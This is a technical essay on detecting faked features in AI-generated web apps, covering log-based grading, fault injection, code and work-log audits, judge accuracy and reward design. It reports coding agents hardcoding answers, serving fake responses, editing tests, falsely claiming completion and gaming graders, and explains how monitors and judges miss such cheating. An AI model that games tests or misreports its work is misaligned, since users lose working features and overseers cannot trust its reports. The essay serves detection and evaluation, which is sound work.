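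It is easier to put a limit on the effect of the judge's mistakes. Four volunteers with computer-science degrees reviewed 200 results from each kind of test. They agreed with 90.5% of the front-end results, 94.0% of the back-end results and 97.5% of the database results. If the judge was wrong in 6% of all back-end tests, and every mistake took away a deserved pass, that would explain at most 6 percentage points of each fall. WebGen-Agent fell by 27.6 points and Bolt.diy by 23.2, so most of their losses must have another cause. FullStack-Dev's fall of 5.6 points could consist entirely of judging errors.

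This assumes that the judge was about equally accurate on every system's apps. The volunteers also saw the same transcripts and logs as the judge, and were asked to decide whether that evidence supported the result, not whether the website worked. Their agreement with the judge makes it unlikely that the judge misread the logs, but it can't rule out that an app saved its data somewhere the log didn't cover.

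Lu and colleagues separately sampled 50 errors from each system and sorted them by hand, which provides the best evidence that many of the lost passes were fakes. Among the back-end errors, 34.3% came from servers that neither read nor wrote the database and gave "a fake response that appears to be correct". Another 33.3% were missing features, and the rest came from servers that failed to start or connect to the database.

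In the table, WebGen-Agent failed 60.4% of the back-end tests under the strict rule, and lost passes made up 27.6 of those 60.4 points, or 46%. The average share across all six systems was 37%, close to the 34.3% from the inspection. If the sampled errors came from apps built with the larger model, which the paper doesn't specify, most lost passes probably belonged to the inspectors' category. That category might include some servers that really kept data in memory, so 34.3% is an upper estimate for hardcoded responses.

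The front-end falls are much smaller, between 1.5 and 5.4 points, and all are below the judging error of 9.5%. The rule can only remove points, so the fact that all six scores fell isn't evidence either. The small falls also don't show that the front ends were mostly genuine, because many front-end tests concern navigation, colours or layout, which need no database, and the rule passes those automatically. The judge's instructions also allow a task that only involves viewing data to pass without any log entries, so a dashboard full of mock data could pass.

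A stricter rule would specify, before anyone sees the app, which reads and writes each test requires. For the booking, the log would have to contain a write with the random name. The judge would then have less to interpret, and a routine read that happened at the same time couldn't satisfy the rule.

### Why five rows are not enough

FullStack-Bench tests the database without performing any action. It extracts the column names and the first five rows of every table and asks a language model whether the database contains, for example, "room bookings with a name and a time". The answer is yes if one table, or several together, can provide the content.

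An agent could satisfy this with one table and five invented bookings. FullStack-Dev's instructions tell its back-end agent to add demonstration data, which is useful to someone trying out a new app but may also help FullStack-Dev in this test. The other systems' instructions don't mention demonstration data. In the manual inspection, 46.7% of the database errors were completely empty databases.

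OpenHands passed 72.5% of the database tests but only 35.8% of the back-end tests with the log rule, and Qwen-Code passed 68.4% and 25.8%. The two sets of tests cover different things, so the figures can't be matched app by app, but they are what one would expect if many apps had suitable tables that the server didn't use properly.

The test does show whether the agent planned to store the right data. A bookings table without a column for the time can't support a booking app. To check that the app uses the table, the grader has to compare the table's contents before and after an action. It should record the number of rows, make one booking with a random name, and look for exactly one new row with that name. Rows planted beforehand won't pass this check. The grader must search the whole table, because a new booking will rarely be among the first five rows.

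### Breaking a connection on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a program reacts. It helps detect faked features because a feature that depends on a connection can't finish its work without it. If the page still reports success after the tester cuts the connection to the server, the success message doesn't depend on the server's response.

Developers normally use the technique to make apps more reliable. *Can My Microservice Tolerate an Unreliable Database?* (2024) describes a form in which a tool intercepts a request before it reaches a service and injects an error, so nobody has to shut the service down. The developer then adds test conditions that describe the correct behaviour during the fault.

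*AppBench*, an early 2025 student project at Stanford by McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues, includes such a tool in its grader for generated apps. Each of its nine app requests has a test script that can intercept and break the app's network requests to see how the interface handles the error. One app request is for a page that fetches the weather for any city from an outside service. If every call to that service fails and the page still shows a temperature for a city nobody has searched before, the number is invented. The project's poster gives overall scores for seven agents but no separate result for this tool, so it doesn't show how many fakes the tool catches.

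In Playwright, the test for the booking app is short:

```js
await page.goto("/rooms/blue");
await page.route("**/api/**", route => route.abort());

await book(page, name, "09:00");
await page.waitForTimeout(5000);
await expect(page.getByText("Booking confirmed")).toBeHidden();
```

The page has to load before the script blocks requests, or there might be no form to fill in. The five-second wait is also necessary because one of the fakes described earlier shows "Saving..." for 800 milliseconds before it prints its message. Without the wait, the last line would run before the message appeared, and the fake would pass.

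The script can also simulate a server that is reachable but broken by returning an error with status 500 instead of dropping the request. Many pages mishandle this case by accident, because the browser's `fetch` function treats a status 500 reply as a completed request, so the page's code has to check for the error. A page without this check will report a booking that the server never made, and it fails this test too.

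Cutting the link between browser and server doesn't expose a fake further back. The hardcoded endpoint needs a browser connection like any other endpoint, so its page will correctly show an error when the request fails. The tester has to cut the connection behind the suspected fake:

| Connection to cut | Fakes that still report success |
|---|---|
| Browser to server | Success messages with no request, data in page memory or local storage |
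| Server to database | Hardcoded server replies, data in the server's memory |
| Server to outside service | Silent fallbacks, imitated payments and emails |

The last two need control over the server's database and outside connections. With Docker Compose, `docker compose stop db` stops a database service named `db` and leaves the web server running. To break an outside connection, the tester can block the service's address or replace the access key with an invalid one. This exposes the silent fallback in the calendar example, where the booking app shows slots at 9:00, 11:00 and 14:00 when it should show an error.

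Some apps legitimately work without a connection. A notes app for travellers may save each note on the phone and send it to the server later, so its "Saved" message is true even on a plane. Other apps show a change immediately and undo it if the server reports an error. The wait in the script gives them time to do this. For an app that works offline, the tester should restore the connection, wait for the data to synchronise and look for the note in a second browser. If the note never appears there, the app isn't synchronising properly.

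A booking is different because two people may want the same slot. An app without a connection can't check whether the Blue Room is still free at 9:00, so it may show "Request saved, waiting for connection" but not "Booking confirmed".

### Test accounts and call logs for outside services

A faked payment can leave a convincing "paid" row in the company's database, so graders need evidence from the outside service. They can get it by using a test payment account and a dummy mail server, like those in Vibe Code Bench.

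With such accounts, a grader can check the deposit for the Blue Room as follows:

1. Give the app the test key and note which payments the account already lists.
2. Make a booking under a random name and copy the payment reference from the page.
3. Ask the payment service for its new payments. There should be exactly one, with the right amount and the same reference.
4. Open the inbox of the dummy mail server and look for a receipt with the random name.
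5. Repeat the booking with one of the test card numbers that the service always declines. The app must not confirm it.

The imitation described earlier fails the third step because the payment service has no record of its reference number. It also fails the fifth because it accepts every card.

The grader should read the service's own records, not a log that the app writes, because an app can log "payment sent" without sending anything. Even a log with no false entries can be incomplete. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents that handle customer accounts, the model judge infers account changes from recorded tool replies, not from the account ledger. The inferred changes can differ from the ledger if the recording loses a reply or puts replies in the wrong order, so an additional audit uses the ledger.

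If there is no test account, the grader can run a stand-in service that records every call. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test eight models. Each model built a small web interface and revised it four times at a user's request. In 50 of the 150 tasks, the interface had to read or change data in a simulated outside system, and the benchmark recorded every call and the system's resulting state.

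A model judge gave each version three scores from 1 to 5, one for its appearance, one for whether it worked, and one for whether the screen, the code, the records and the model's accompanying message agreed. A claim that something was "saved" or "submitted" lowered the third score if no evidence supported it. A version passed only if it scored at least 4 on all three.

On average, 25.0% of versions connected to an outside system passed, compared with 47.6% of interactive tools that needed no outside system. Part of this difference comes from stricter grading, since connected tasks had about twice as many requirements per version. The strongest models did much better, with pass rates of 62.8% for GPT-5.5 and 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

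Peng and colleagues also assigned one main cause to each of 2,750 failed versions. In 289 (about 11%), the interface didn't match the outside system. Another 460 (about 17%) had controls that looked usable but weren't connected to anything. Both groups can include honest mistakes as well as fakes. None of the six categories separately covers false claims in the model's message, so the study gives no rate for those.

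One of their examples shows why the call log matters. Claude Opus 4.7 built a planning board for a film festival, where users could hold a time slot for a film. The board received 5 for appearance and 4 for agreement. But the code sent outdated or mismatched tokens with each request, and the festival's simulated system rejected every attempt to hold a slot. The browser agent tried several routes in 17 steps, and none succeeded. A screenshot would have suggested a finished feature. The log contained the rejected calls and the reason for them. It also showed that the fault was a bug rather than faked functionality, because the code had tried to hold the slot.

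Some of the simulated systems contain traps like those in real payment services. In a task about a pharmacy's insurance approvals, only one tool saves the user's decision. Other tools return a draft receipt or an optimistic status, and an interface that presents either one as final misleads the user, because the decision hasn't been saved. The booking app could make the same mistake with a payment that the service lists as "pending", so the third step above should also check the payment's status.

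Graders still need to click through the app when they have a call log. Peng and colleagues tested their judge on 240 versions, half of which deserved to pass. With all the evidence, it was right in 87.5% of cases. Without the record of the browser agent's actions, it was right in only 55.0%, barely better than chance, although it still had the system's logs, the source code and a screenshot. The log shows which calls the app made, but the judge also needs to know what the user was trying to do at the time and what appeared on the screen. Peng and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the logs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the logs contributed.

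Stand-in services are also more reliable than real ones. The simulated systems in this benchmark always respond the same way and never have outages, expired logins or limits on the number of calls. Silent fallbacks appear in exactly those conditions. A grader with a real test account can create one of those conditions by changing one character of the key before making a booking. If the app still shows "Deposit paid" after the payment service rejects the call, it has faked the payment.

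## Reading the source code and the agent's work log

An ordinary browser test can't detect the booking app's calendar fallback while the connection works, but a reader can find it in a few lines of the source code without cutting the connection. Reading code is an easy way to find fakes that haven't run yet, such as dormant fallbacks and stubs in features nobody has tried. It is less reliable for deciding whether a feature works, so an auditor should confirm each suspicion in the running app.

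### A code audit in five steps

The audit starts with a text search for words that often mark unfinished work:

```bash
grep -rniE "mock|dummy|sample|placeholder|to ?do|for now|in a real app" src server
```

Many matches will be harmless, especially in test files, where mocks are normal. The search would also miss the three invented bookings described earlier, because their code contains none of these words. To find those, the auditor can search the project for a name shown on the screen, such as Priya Shah. If the name is in the page's own code, the list is mock data. If it is in a script that fills the database with demonstration rows, the page may still read real records, which the auditor can check by making a new booking.

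The second step is to follow one feature from the button to the stored row, and from there to a colleague's screen:

| Place in the code | What a working app has there | What a fake may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Book" button | A handler that calls `book` | No handler |
| `book` | A request containing the name and slot | A timer and a message |
| `/api/bookings` | Code that uses the name it receives | A fixed reply |
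| `isSlotFree` | A database query | `return true` |
| Saving the booking | A write to a table that exists | A list in memory |
| "Today's bookings" | A request that reads the same table | A fixed list |

The auditor has to open every function along this path, because a stub such as `isSlotFree` looks convincing in the line that calls it.

The third step is to look for functions that nothing calls. An agent might write a working `saveBooking`, run into a database error and connect the button to a function that only prints the message. Searching for `saveBooking` would then find its definition but no call. Knip, a tool for JavaScript projects, can list unused files and exports. Some results may be false alarms, because frameworks such as Next.js call certain code based on its file name or location.

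Next, the auditor compares constants in the code with values in the tests. This function passes a test that books the Blue Room once and expects "2 slots free":

```js
function slotsLeft(room, bookings) {
  if (room === "blue" && bookings.length === 1) return 2;
  return 3;
}
```

Both "blue" and 2 appear in the test. The match on "blue" is weak evidence of faking because the company asked for the Blue Room by name, but the app should have calculated the 2. A match is stronger evidence if the agent could read the tests.

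The last step is to change the suspicious input slightly and run the app again. A working app would show 1 free slot after a second booking, but this one goes back to 3.

### TestJack's audit rules and results

Yao and colleagues gave similar instructions to TestJack's auditing agent, which works with three copies of a project: one with the coding agent's changes, one with a known correct solution and one with neither. A test that passes on the unchanged copy gives no evidence about the coding agent's work. A generated app usually starts from an empty folder, but a grader can do a similar check by running the tests on a deliberately fake app, such as the page that only prints "Booking confirmed". If the fake app passes a test, that test needs another assertion.

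TestJack's auditor then finds the new code that the official tests never run. If the request requires the behaviour in that code, the auditor must write its own test for it. It also looks for hardcoded answers, special treatment of tested inputs, interference with the test software and code that detects when a test is running. In a web app, detection code might read `navigator.webdriver`, a value browsers set when a program controls them. To find a "stub-with-tested-veneer", the auditor lists every function, option and behaviour named in the request and checks that each one works.

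Other rules keep the auditor from flagging legitimate code. A constant is not suspicious if the request specifies it, like the 280-character limit in the Zeeter app. A solution may differ from the reference if it still does what the user asked. A finding counts only as a note unless a test demonstrates the fault. If the evidence fits both an incomplete solution and deliberate gaming, the auditor must choose the milder verdict.

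One audit examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to make Navidrome, a music server, record each album's image files. The model wrote code to find the files and added a field for them to the program's album record, but never created the database column the field needed. The submission still passed, because the only graded test checked that the program found `cover.jpg` in a folder. The official tests ran just 6.7% of the lines the model added. TestJack's own test ran the app's database set-up and failed because the column was missing. An auditor who traced an image from the folder to the stored row would have found the same gap.

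In another case, the book catalogue Open Library needed a way to move readers' notes between book records and count the notes that couldn't move because of a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's code returned the constant 1 whenever there was a conflict, which was correct for the single conflict in the official test but wrong when there were two. Yao and colleagues didn't treat the constant alone as proof of gaming, because the example in the request included "one failure". They relied more on tests showing that the code also left behind notes that could have moved and could still delete conflicting ones.

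The audits rejected between 7.6% of passing submissions on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing submissions. They rejected 43.5% on DeepSWE, although its developers had written the tests by hand to avoid weak ones. These rejections lowered the overall success rate on the five benchmarks from 50.6% to 33.2%.

On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues compared costs, a full audit cost about $9 per submission. A cheaper version, at about $1.40, audited a few submissions for each task and reused the resulting tests on the others. It caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit rejected, but only 49.2% of the submissions it rejected were also rejected by the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague requests. A grader who uses one set of tests on several booking apps therefore has to make sure that the tests don't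 require details the company left open.

### How EvilGenie compared three detectors

TestJack writes new tests after seeing the code. Holding out some existing tests takes less work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with two others on 154 hard programming puzzles. Each agent received the puzzle, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and a script that ran them, and could read or change all four. The researchers removed a random 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to 10, without telling the agents. An agent that copied the expected answers from the visible file would probably fail the hidden cases.

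The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 puzzles with clear requirements, Codex hardcoded answers once and Claude three times, while Gemini changed the test script once. Claude also submitted 30 "heuristic" solutions, which handled some inputs properly and used a shortcut for the rest. One solved small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed the heuristic solutions as misbehaviour but did not count them as reward hacking.

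In the other nine puzzles, the tests contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hardcoded answers in four of these, Claude in three and Gemini in two.

| Detector | What raised a flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A solution passed every visible test but failed a hidden one | 14 flags: 7 for reward hacking, 3 for heuristics and 4 for honest mistakes |
| Model judge (GPT-5) | The judge read the puzzle and the final code and suspected cheating | Missed 2 of 12 known cases and wrongly flagged 3 solutions |
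| Test-file check | The agent edited or deleted a test file | Flagged only Gemini, whose submitted solutions were correct in these cases |

The held-out tests missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every visible and held-out test. Both sets of tests came from the same collection, so they had the same gaps. Another 24 heuristics failed a visible test, so they didn't meet the condition for a flag.

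The model judge did better, making one error on the clear puzzles. Its figures cover 308 solutions from Codex and Claude, but 12 known cases are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. People also mainly reviewed solutions that a detector had already flagged, so cheating that every detector missed would not appear in the results.

Gabor and colleagues later added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro. They found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, although it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. These runs used GPT-5 as the judge and omitted the held-out tests, so they update the cheating rates but don't repeat the comparison of detectors.

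### Which results carry over to apps

The puzzles have exact answers, so hidden tests are easy to produce and score. In an app, hidden inputs work best for features that calculate something, such as a price or a summary. If the fake ignores its input, as the page that prints "Booking confirmed" does, the hidden test has to check a different result of the same action. For example, if the agent can see a test for the confirmation message, the hidden test could open a colleague's page and look for the booking.

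The test-file check applies only to files the grader supplies, because an agent building a new app writes its own tests and has good reasons to edit them.

The judge's accuracy is the result least likely to carry over to full applications, because the judge read one short program at a time. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be easier to detect in contest puzzles than in large projects. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts on more complex tasks, compared with 1% in EvilGenie.

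*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on a harder set of 517 records of coding sessions. A language model wrote the records and software engineers checked them; 268 contained cheating. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on cheating and honest sessions and penalises both misses and false alarms. The judges had more trouble with cheating that they could recognise only by understanding what the code was for.

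These models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The improvement from comparison suggests a grader could show the judge several apps built from the same request. For example, a booking endpoint that never uses a database might stand out next to four that do.

### What the work log adds

A work log records what the agent wrote, which commands it ran and what those commands returned. Suppose the agent finds no key for the mail service and writes that it will use a sample receipt "for now". It then builds the remaining pages and says in its closing message that email receipts work. The code contains the fake receipt, and the log shows that the agent had noted the substitution before claiming success.

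An auditor can compare each claim in the closing message with the log and the code:

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Check in the code or the app |
|---|---|---|
| "The app emails a receipt" | The mail service accepted a message | `sendReceipt` contacts the service, and a receipt arrives |
| "The app saves bookings" | The agent made a booking and read it back | The path from the button to the database is complete |
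| "All tests pass" | The agent ran every test after its last edit | The tests use the app's real parts |

The timing in the last row matters because an agent may deliver a version it never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results on two development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Nine final reports in that benchmark contradicted the records, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. The 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure had no such contradictions. The sample is small, but it suggests that auditors should spend more time checking claims of success than admissions of failure.

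Coding agents often make unsupported claims in ordinary development work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure includes wrong explanations and claims that went further than the evidence, so it isn't a rate of faked features.

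In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment. Every block did, so none of the commands ran, and the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server. The failure was a bug, since the code had attempted the repair, but the agent's closing message was still wrong.

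Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares a report with the log. It checks for misreported observations, evidence that doesn't support the claim, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. On 419 reports it reached a macro F1 of 93%. GPT-6 Astra, the model used in the detector, scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Checking for specific problems seems to help, although the same team developed the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector.

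An auditor also has to read the log together with the agent's closing report, or they may accuse an honest agent. In a small pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a coding agent faced tests that contradicted each other. A label based only on the agent's actions classified nine runs as falsely "done" because the agent had edited a test. In all nine, the agent had disclosed the edit in its closing report.

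Descriptions of code changes need the same care. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that, of the mismatches between agents' descriptions and their proposed changes, 45.4% were claims of changes that the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code, with an average similarity of 0.94 on one measure, against 0.93 for people's. But similarity is a weak test for fakes, because the description "checks whether the slot is free" closely matches a function named `isSlotFree` even if that function always returns true.

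Yao and colleagues rightly allow the log only as supporting evidence. An agent may write "for now" and replace the sample data twenty steps later, leaving a suspicious sentence in the log of a working app. A log without such a sentence doesn't show that a feature is real, and some graders receive no log. The log is most useful for choosing what to test, such as the receipt in the example above.

### Working code that users cannot reach

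An app can contain all the code for a feature and still not let anyone use it:

```jsx
<Route path="/rooms/:id" element={<BookingPage />} />

<a href="/room/blue">Book the Blue Room</a>
```

Tracing should start on the page where the user arrives, because a feature's code can work even when users can't reach it. If a booking page is at `/rooms/blue` but the only link to it leads to `/room/blue`, users never see the page. An auditor who starts at its "Book" button will still find a working handler, server and database, and may give the feature full marks. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) object to grading from source code alone because a broken button on the first page can block everything behind it while the code for those features is still there.

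Liu and colleagues combine code and browser evidence by adding counters that record which parts of the program run. A browser agent explores the app without seeing its code. If three actions in a row run no new code, a second model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try. On 360 apps built by Claude Opus 5, these suggestions raised the median share of functions executed from 91.9% to 94.3%. Apps that stayed below 70% typically had a fault that kept the agent from going further, such as an error on the first page.

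Code that still hasn't run after a thorough exploration may be unreachable, or it may be a fallback that runs only after a failure. But the counters can't identify a fake that does run. The page that only prints "Booking confirmed" reaches 100% as soon as someone submits the form. The benchmark covers only front-end tasks, so its results don't show how well the method works on server code.

### How far to trust a flag

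Suppose a model judge reads the code of 1,000 features, of which 200 are fake. It catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show what a grader can expect from a fairly accurate judge:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The judge raises 260 flags, and 180 of them are right:

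$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{180}{260} \approx 0.69$$

Almost one in three flags is on a genuine feature, and that proportion rises as coding agents improve and fake fewer features. If only 50 of the 1,000 features were fake, the same judge would raise 140 flags, and 45 of them (32%) would be correct.

Real judges may also be less accurate than the invented one, which would score about 90% on Deshpande and colleagues' measure and mix of sessions, compared with 63% for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues' judge agreed with people on only about four outcomes in five. If a judge caught 70% of the 200 fakes and wrongly flagged 30% of the other features, it would raise 380 flags, of which 140 (37%) would be right.

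Sending every flag straight back to the coding agent for repair could damage working features. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and removed the feature in the other 20%. When an external checker was used, it found nothing to correct, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs.

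The grader should therefore test a flagged feature at runtime before anyone fails it or asks for a repair. That means testing 260 features instead of 1,000. In its report, the judge can identify the suspicious line and a test that would expose a fake, such as cutting the calendar connection or booking one slot twice.

This still leaves the 20 fakes that the judge missed among 740 unflagged features. A random sample of 100 of those features would contain about three fakes on average. By testing such a sample, the grader can estimate roughly how many fakes the judge is missing. Testing flagged features can't provide that estimate, however many the grader tests.

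## Why agents fake features and how rewards can discourage it

Faked features have five plausible causes: rewards based only on the interface, training examples full of mock data, missing keys and services, requests that don't mention storage, and inability to build the real feature. Studies of whole apps haven't yet separated these causes, which can also reinforce one another. For example, an agent has two reasons to write a fake if it can't connect a database and was trained with full reward for convincing pages.

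### Five possible causes

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever its reward measures, which may be less than the user wanted. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, using three different judges. Two of them assessed pages without operating them, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing ever longer styling and browser code. The third watched recordings of a script using each page. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. The experiment didn't count faked features, and padding isn't the same thing, but a judge that never sees a button pressed could also reward one that does nothing.

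A model may also fake features because it was trained on so many examples of mock data. Programming tutorials often use invented records to avoid explaining databases in a lesson about tables. That explanation for faked features is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without such examples.

Later training can add to the habit of faking features. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models write a whole web page as a single React file, which a build script turns into a static site with no server of its own. Yet the requests collected for it call for back-end functions such as user accounts, and one published specification describes a stock report with a live price for Apple. The page could fetch the price from an outside service, but inventing one is much easier. Tsai and colleagues trained two small models with the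 same kind of set-up, although they left out tasks that began with a login page. Such training probably gives a model practice in imitating back ends.

The best experimental evidence suggests that agents cheat more when they face an obstacle they can't remove. When Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests, they cheated in 23.6% of runs. On nine problems with correct tests, cheating was close to zero, and EvilGenie showed a similar contrast. An agent without a mail key faces a comparable obstacle, because honest work can't produce the receipt that the user expects. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of problems may differ in more than their tests, and programming puzzles differ from apps. Still, it fits DAPLab's observation that agents invented keys instead of asking for them.

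The contrast between the screenshot experiment and the apps built from detailed specifications suggests that vague requests probably contribute to faking too. Training tasks can also be vague. The Qwen Team found one whose entire instruction was "do-while loop", although its tests also required support for a different operator. A model can't infer that requirement from the instruction, so one that correctly implemented only the loop would fail.

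Some models can't build working features. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) started with a small model whose websites passed interactive checks only 1.59% of the time. A page whose features don't work may be the best such a model can do.

Inability only partly explains why agents fake features, however. Lu and colleagues compared six systems that used the same model. FullStack-Dev lost only 7% of its back-end passes to the database rule, while the others lost at least 41%, so the model could evidently write a server that used a database. But FullStack-Dev's ready-made template and specialised agents may also have made the task easier. A model that can write a database query might still fail to get a database running in an empty project.

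The comparison therefore shows that the rate of fakes depends on the set-up as well as the model. It doesn't show that the other five systems could have built real back ends but took a shortcut. Giving all six the same template would help to test that.

### How a coding model games its tests

The Qwen Team give much more detailed evidence of gaming in another kind of work, repairing and extending existing software. Each task came from a real change to a public project, and the model was rewarded for passing the project's tests. An automated reviewer then read the record of each attempt and looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of all attempts.

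| Behaviour | Example | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | Adding a special case for a test's sample input | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | Looking up the number of the original change | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Planning around the grader | Keeping an edit because of what hidden tests might do | 8.78% | 56.39% |
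| Changing how the tests run | Altering time limits or skipping tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix online | Searching for the exact title of the bug report | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fetching the solution itself | Downloading the original code change | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing the tests or expected answers | Weakening an assertion | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Pass rates were above average only for the two behaviours that look for an outside solution. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it, which may explain why searching the history helped so little. The low pass rates for tampering don't prove that it is useless, because models may resort to it mainly on tasks they are already failing.

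These percentages aren't rates of proven cheating. Programmers often have good reasons to read a project's history. In the published example of changing the tests, the model created an extra test file to reproduce a bug, despite an instruction to leave the tests alone. That broke a rule, but it is much less serious than rewriting the expected answer.

For generated apps, the most relevant behaviour is fitting code to visible tests. For example, a page might print "Booking confirmed" because a test looks for those words. Downloading the solution is less of a risk when the user has asked for a new app, since there is usually no official solution to find.

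### What happened when training penalised shortcuts

The Qwen Team also trained a model with and without a monitor. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network access and edits against a list of risky patterns, and a match reduced the reward. After each round of training, a reviewing agent read new attempts, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Recurring tricks went onto the list for the next round.

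These are the averages over three benchmarks, with the total added:

| Share of attempts that | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Its total was almost 8 percentage points higher, but more than 40% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut.

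An important weakness of this result is that the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes counted as clean, so any trick it missed would count as honest work. Updating the list makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Having an independent reviewer read a sample of the clean passes would give a better estimate of how many were honest.

### The case against relying on one reward

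*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single reward is enough, because a good one needs three properties that are hard to combine: it must be practical to run on a very large number of attempts, reflect what the user wanted, and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Tests are practical to run at that scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges cover more, but a stronger model can learn their weaknesses. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to fool, but they are too slow and expensive for training.

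Model judges can also be less reliable than their rankings suggest. The Qwen Team's judge for web pages, which used source code and screenshots, ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.905, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Reinforcement learning depends on individual scores, so a judge that ranks models accurately may still be a poor source of rewards.

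Users' reactions are another possible reward. The Qwen Team collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at their company, and had a model label the engineers' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on these labels raised scores on five coding benchmarks. But the team assumes that a user who accepts a result and moves on to a new request has implicitly approved it. Senior engineers may well notice a missing database, but a customer could see "Booking confirmed" and next ask for a green button. That reaction would count as approval of a fake feature, and a model trained on it could learn to fake features.

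The team's work on whole projects comes closest to app building. An evaluator agent received a specification and a finished codebase, listed requirements and scored the result. At first it often read the code without running it and passed plausible code that didn't work. It sometimes repaired the code before grading it. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four versions 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. A still longer set of rules lowered this to 59.6%, so adding instructions can make a judge worse.

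The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Their experiments support the narrower claim that test results alone and judges that never used the page both became misleading under training, and that more varied checks worked better. That is still a good reason to keep inspecting high-scoring apps during training and to add a check whenever a new kind of fake appears.

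### Three rewards for generated web pages

Three research groups have designed rewards specifically for training models to write web pages. The rewards differ mainly in how much of a page's behaviour they measure.

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses screenshots to grade pages. The system opens each page in a browser and takes three screenshots, one after loading and two more at intervals of about a second. A model that can read both text and images then scores the page from the request, the code and the screenshots. If any required screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero, so code that doesn't produce a page earns nothing.

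The coding model also receives written feedback and can revise its page, but a revision counts only if it beats the best score so far. Li and colleagues first tried penalising revisions that made a page worse. The model responded by revising less often, which avoided the penalty without improving its work.

On a visual benchmark scored from 0 to 100, training on the visual score raised a small Qwen model from 21.59 to 24.89. Adding the rule about invalid screenshots raised it to 25.84, and adding the rule about revisions raised it to 27.88. But better-looking pages don't reliably work better. With the visual reward but no revisions, the Qwen model's pass rate on a set of front-end unit tests fell from 65.00% to 63.25%, while a Llama model's rose from 57.50% to 61.75%.

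Jiang and colleagues considered having a browser agent test every page during training, but judged this "prohibitively expensive" and expected unreliable scores. They used a series of cheaper checks instead. A program first checks that the required files and commands are there, then builds the site and opens it. A site that fails the file checks or the build gets zero. The others get:

$$R = s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{func}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{cot}}$$

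Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is a score from 0 to 5 that a vision model gives the screenshots. The functional score $s_{\text{func}}$ is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether any button works. The last term, $s_{\text{cot}}$, is 1 if the model wrote its reasoning in the required format. Appearance therefore accounts for up to 5 of the 5.2 available points, or 96%.

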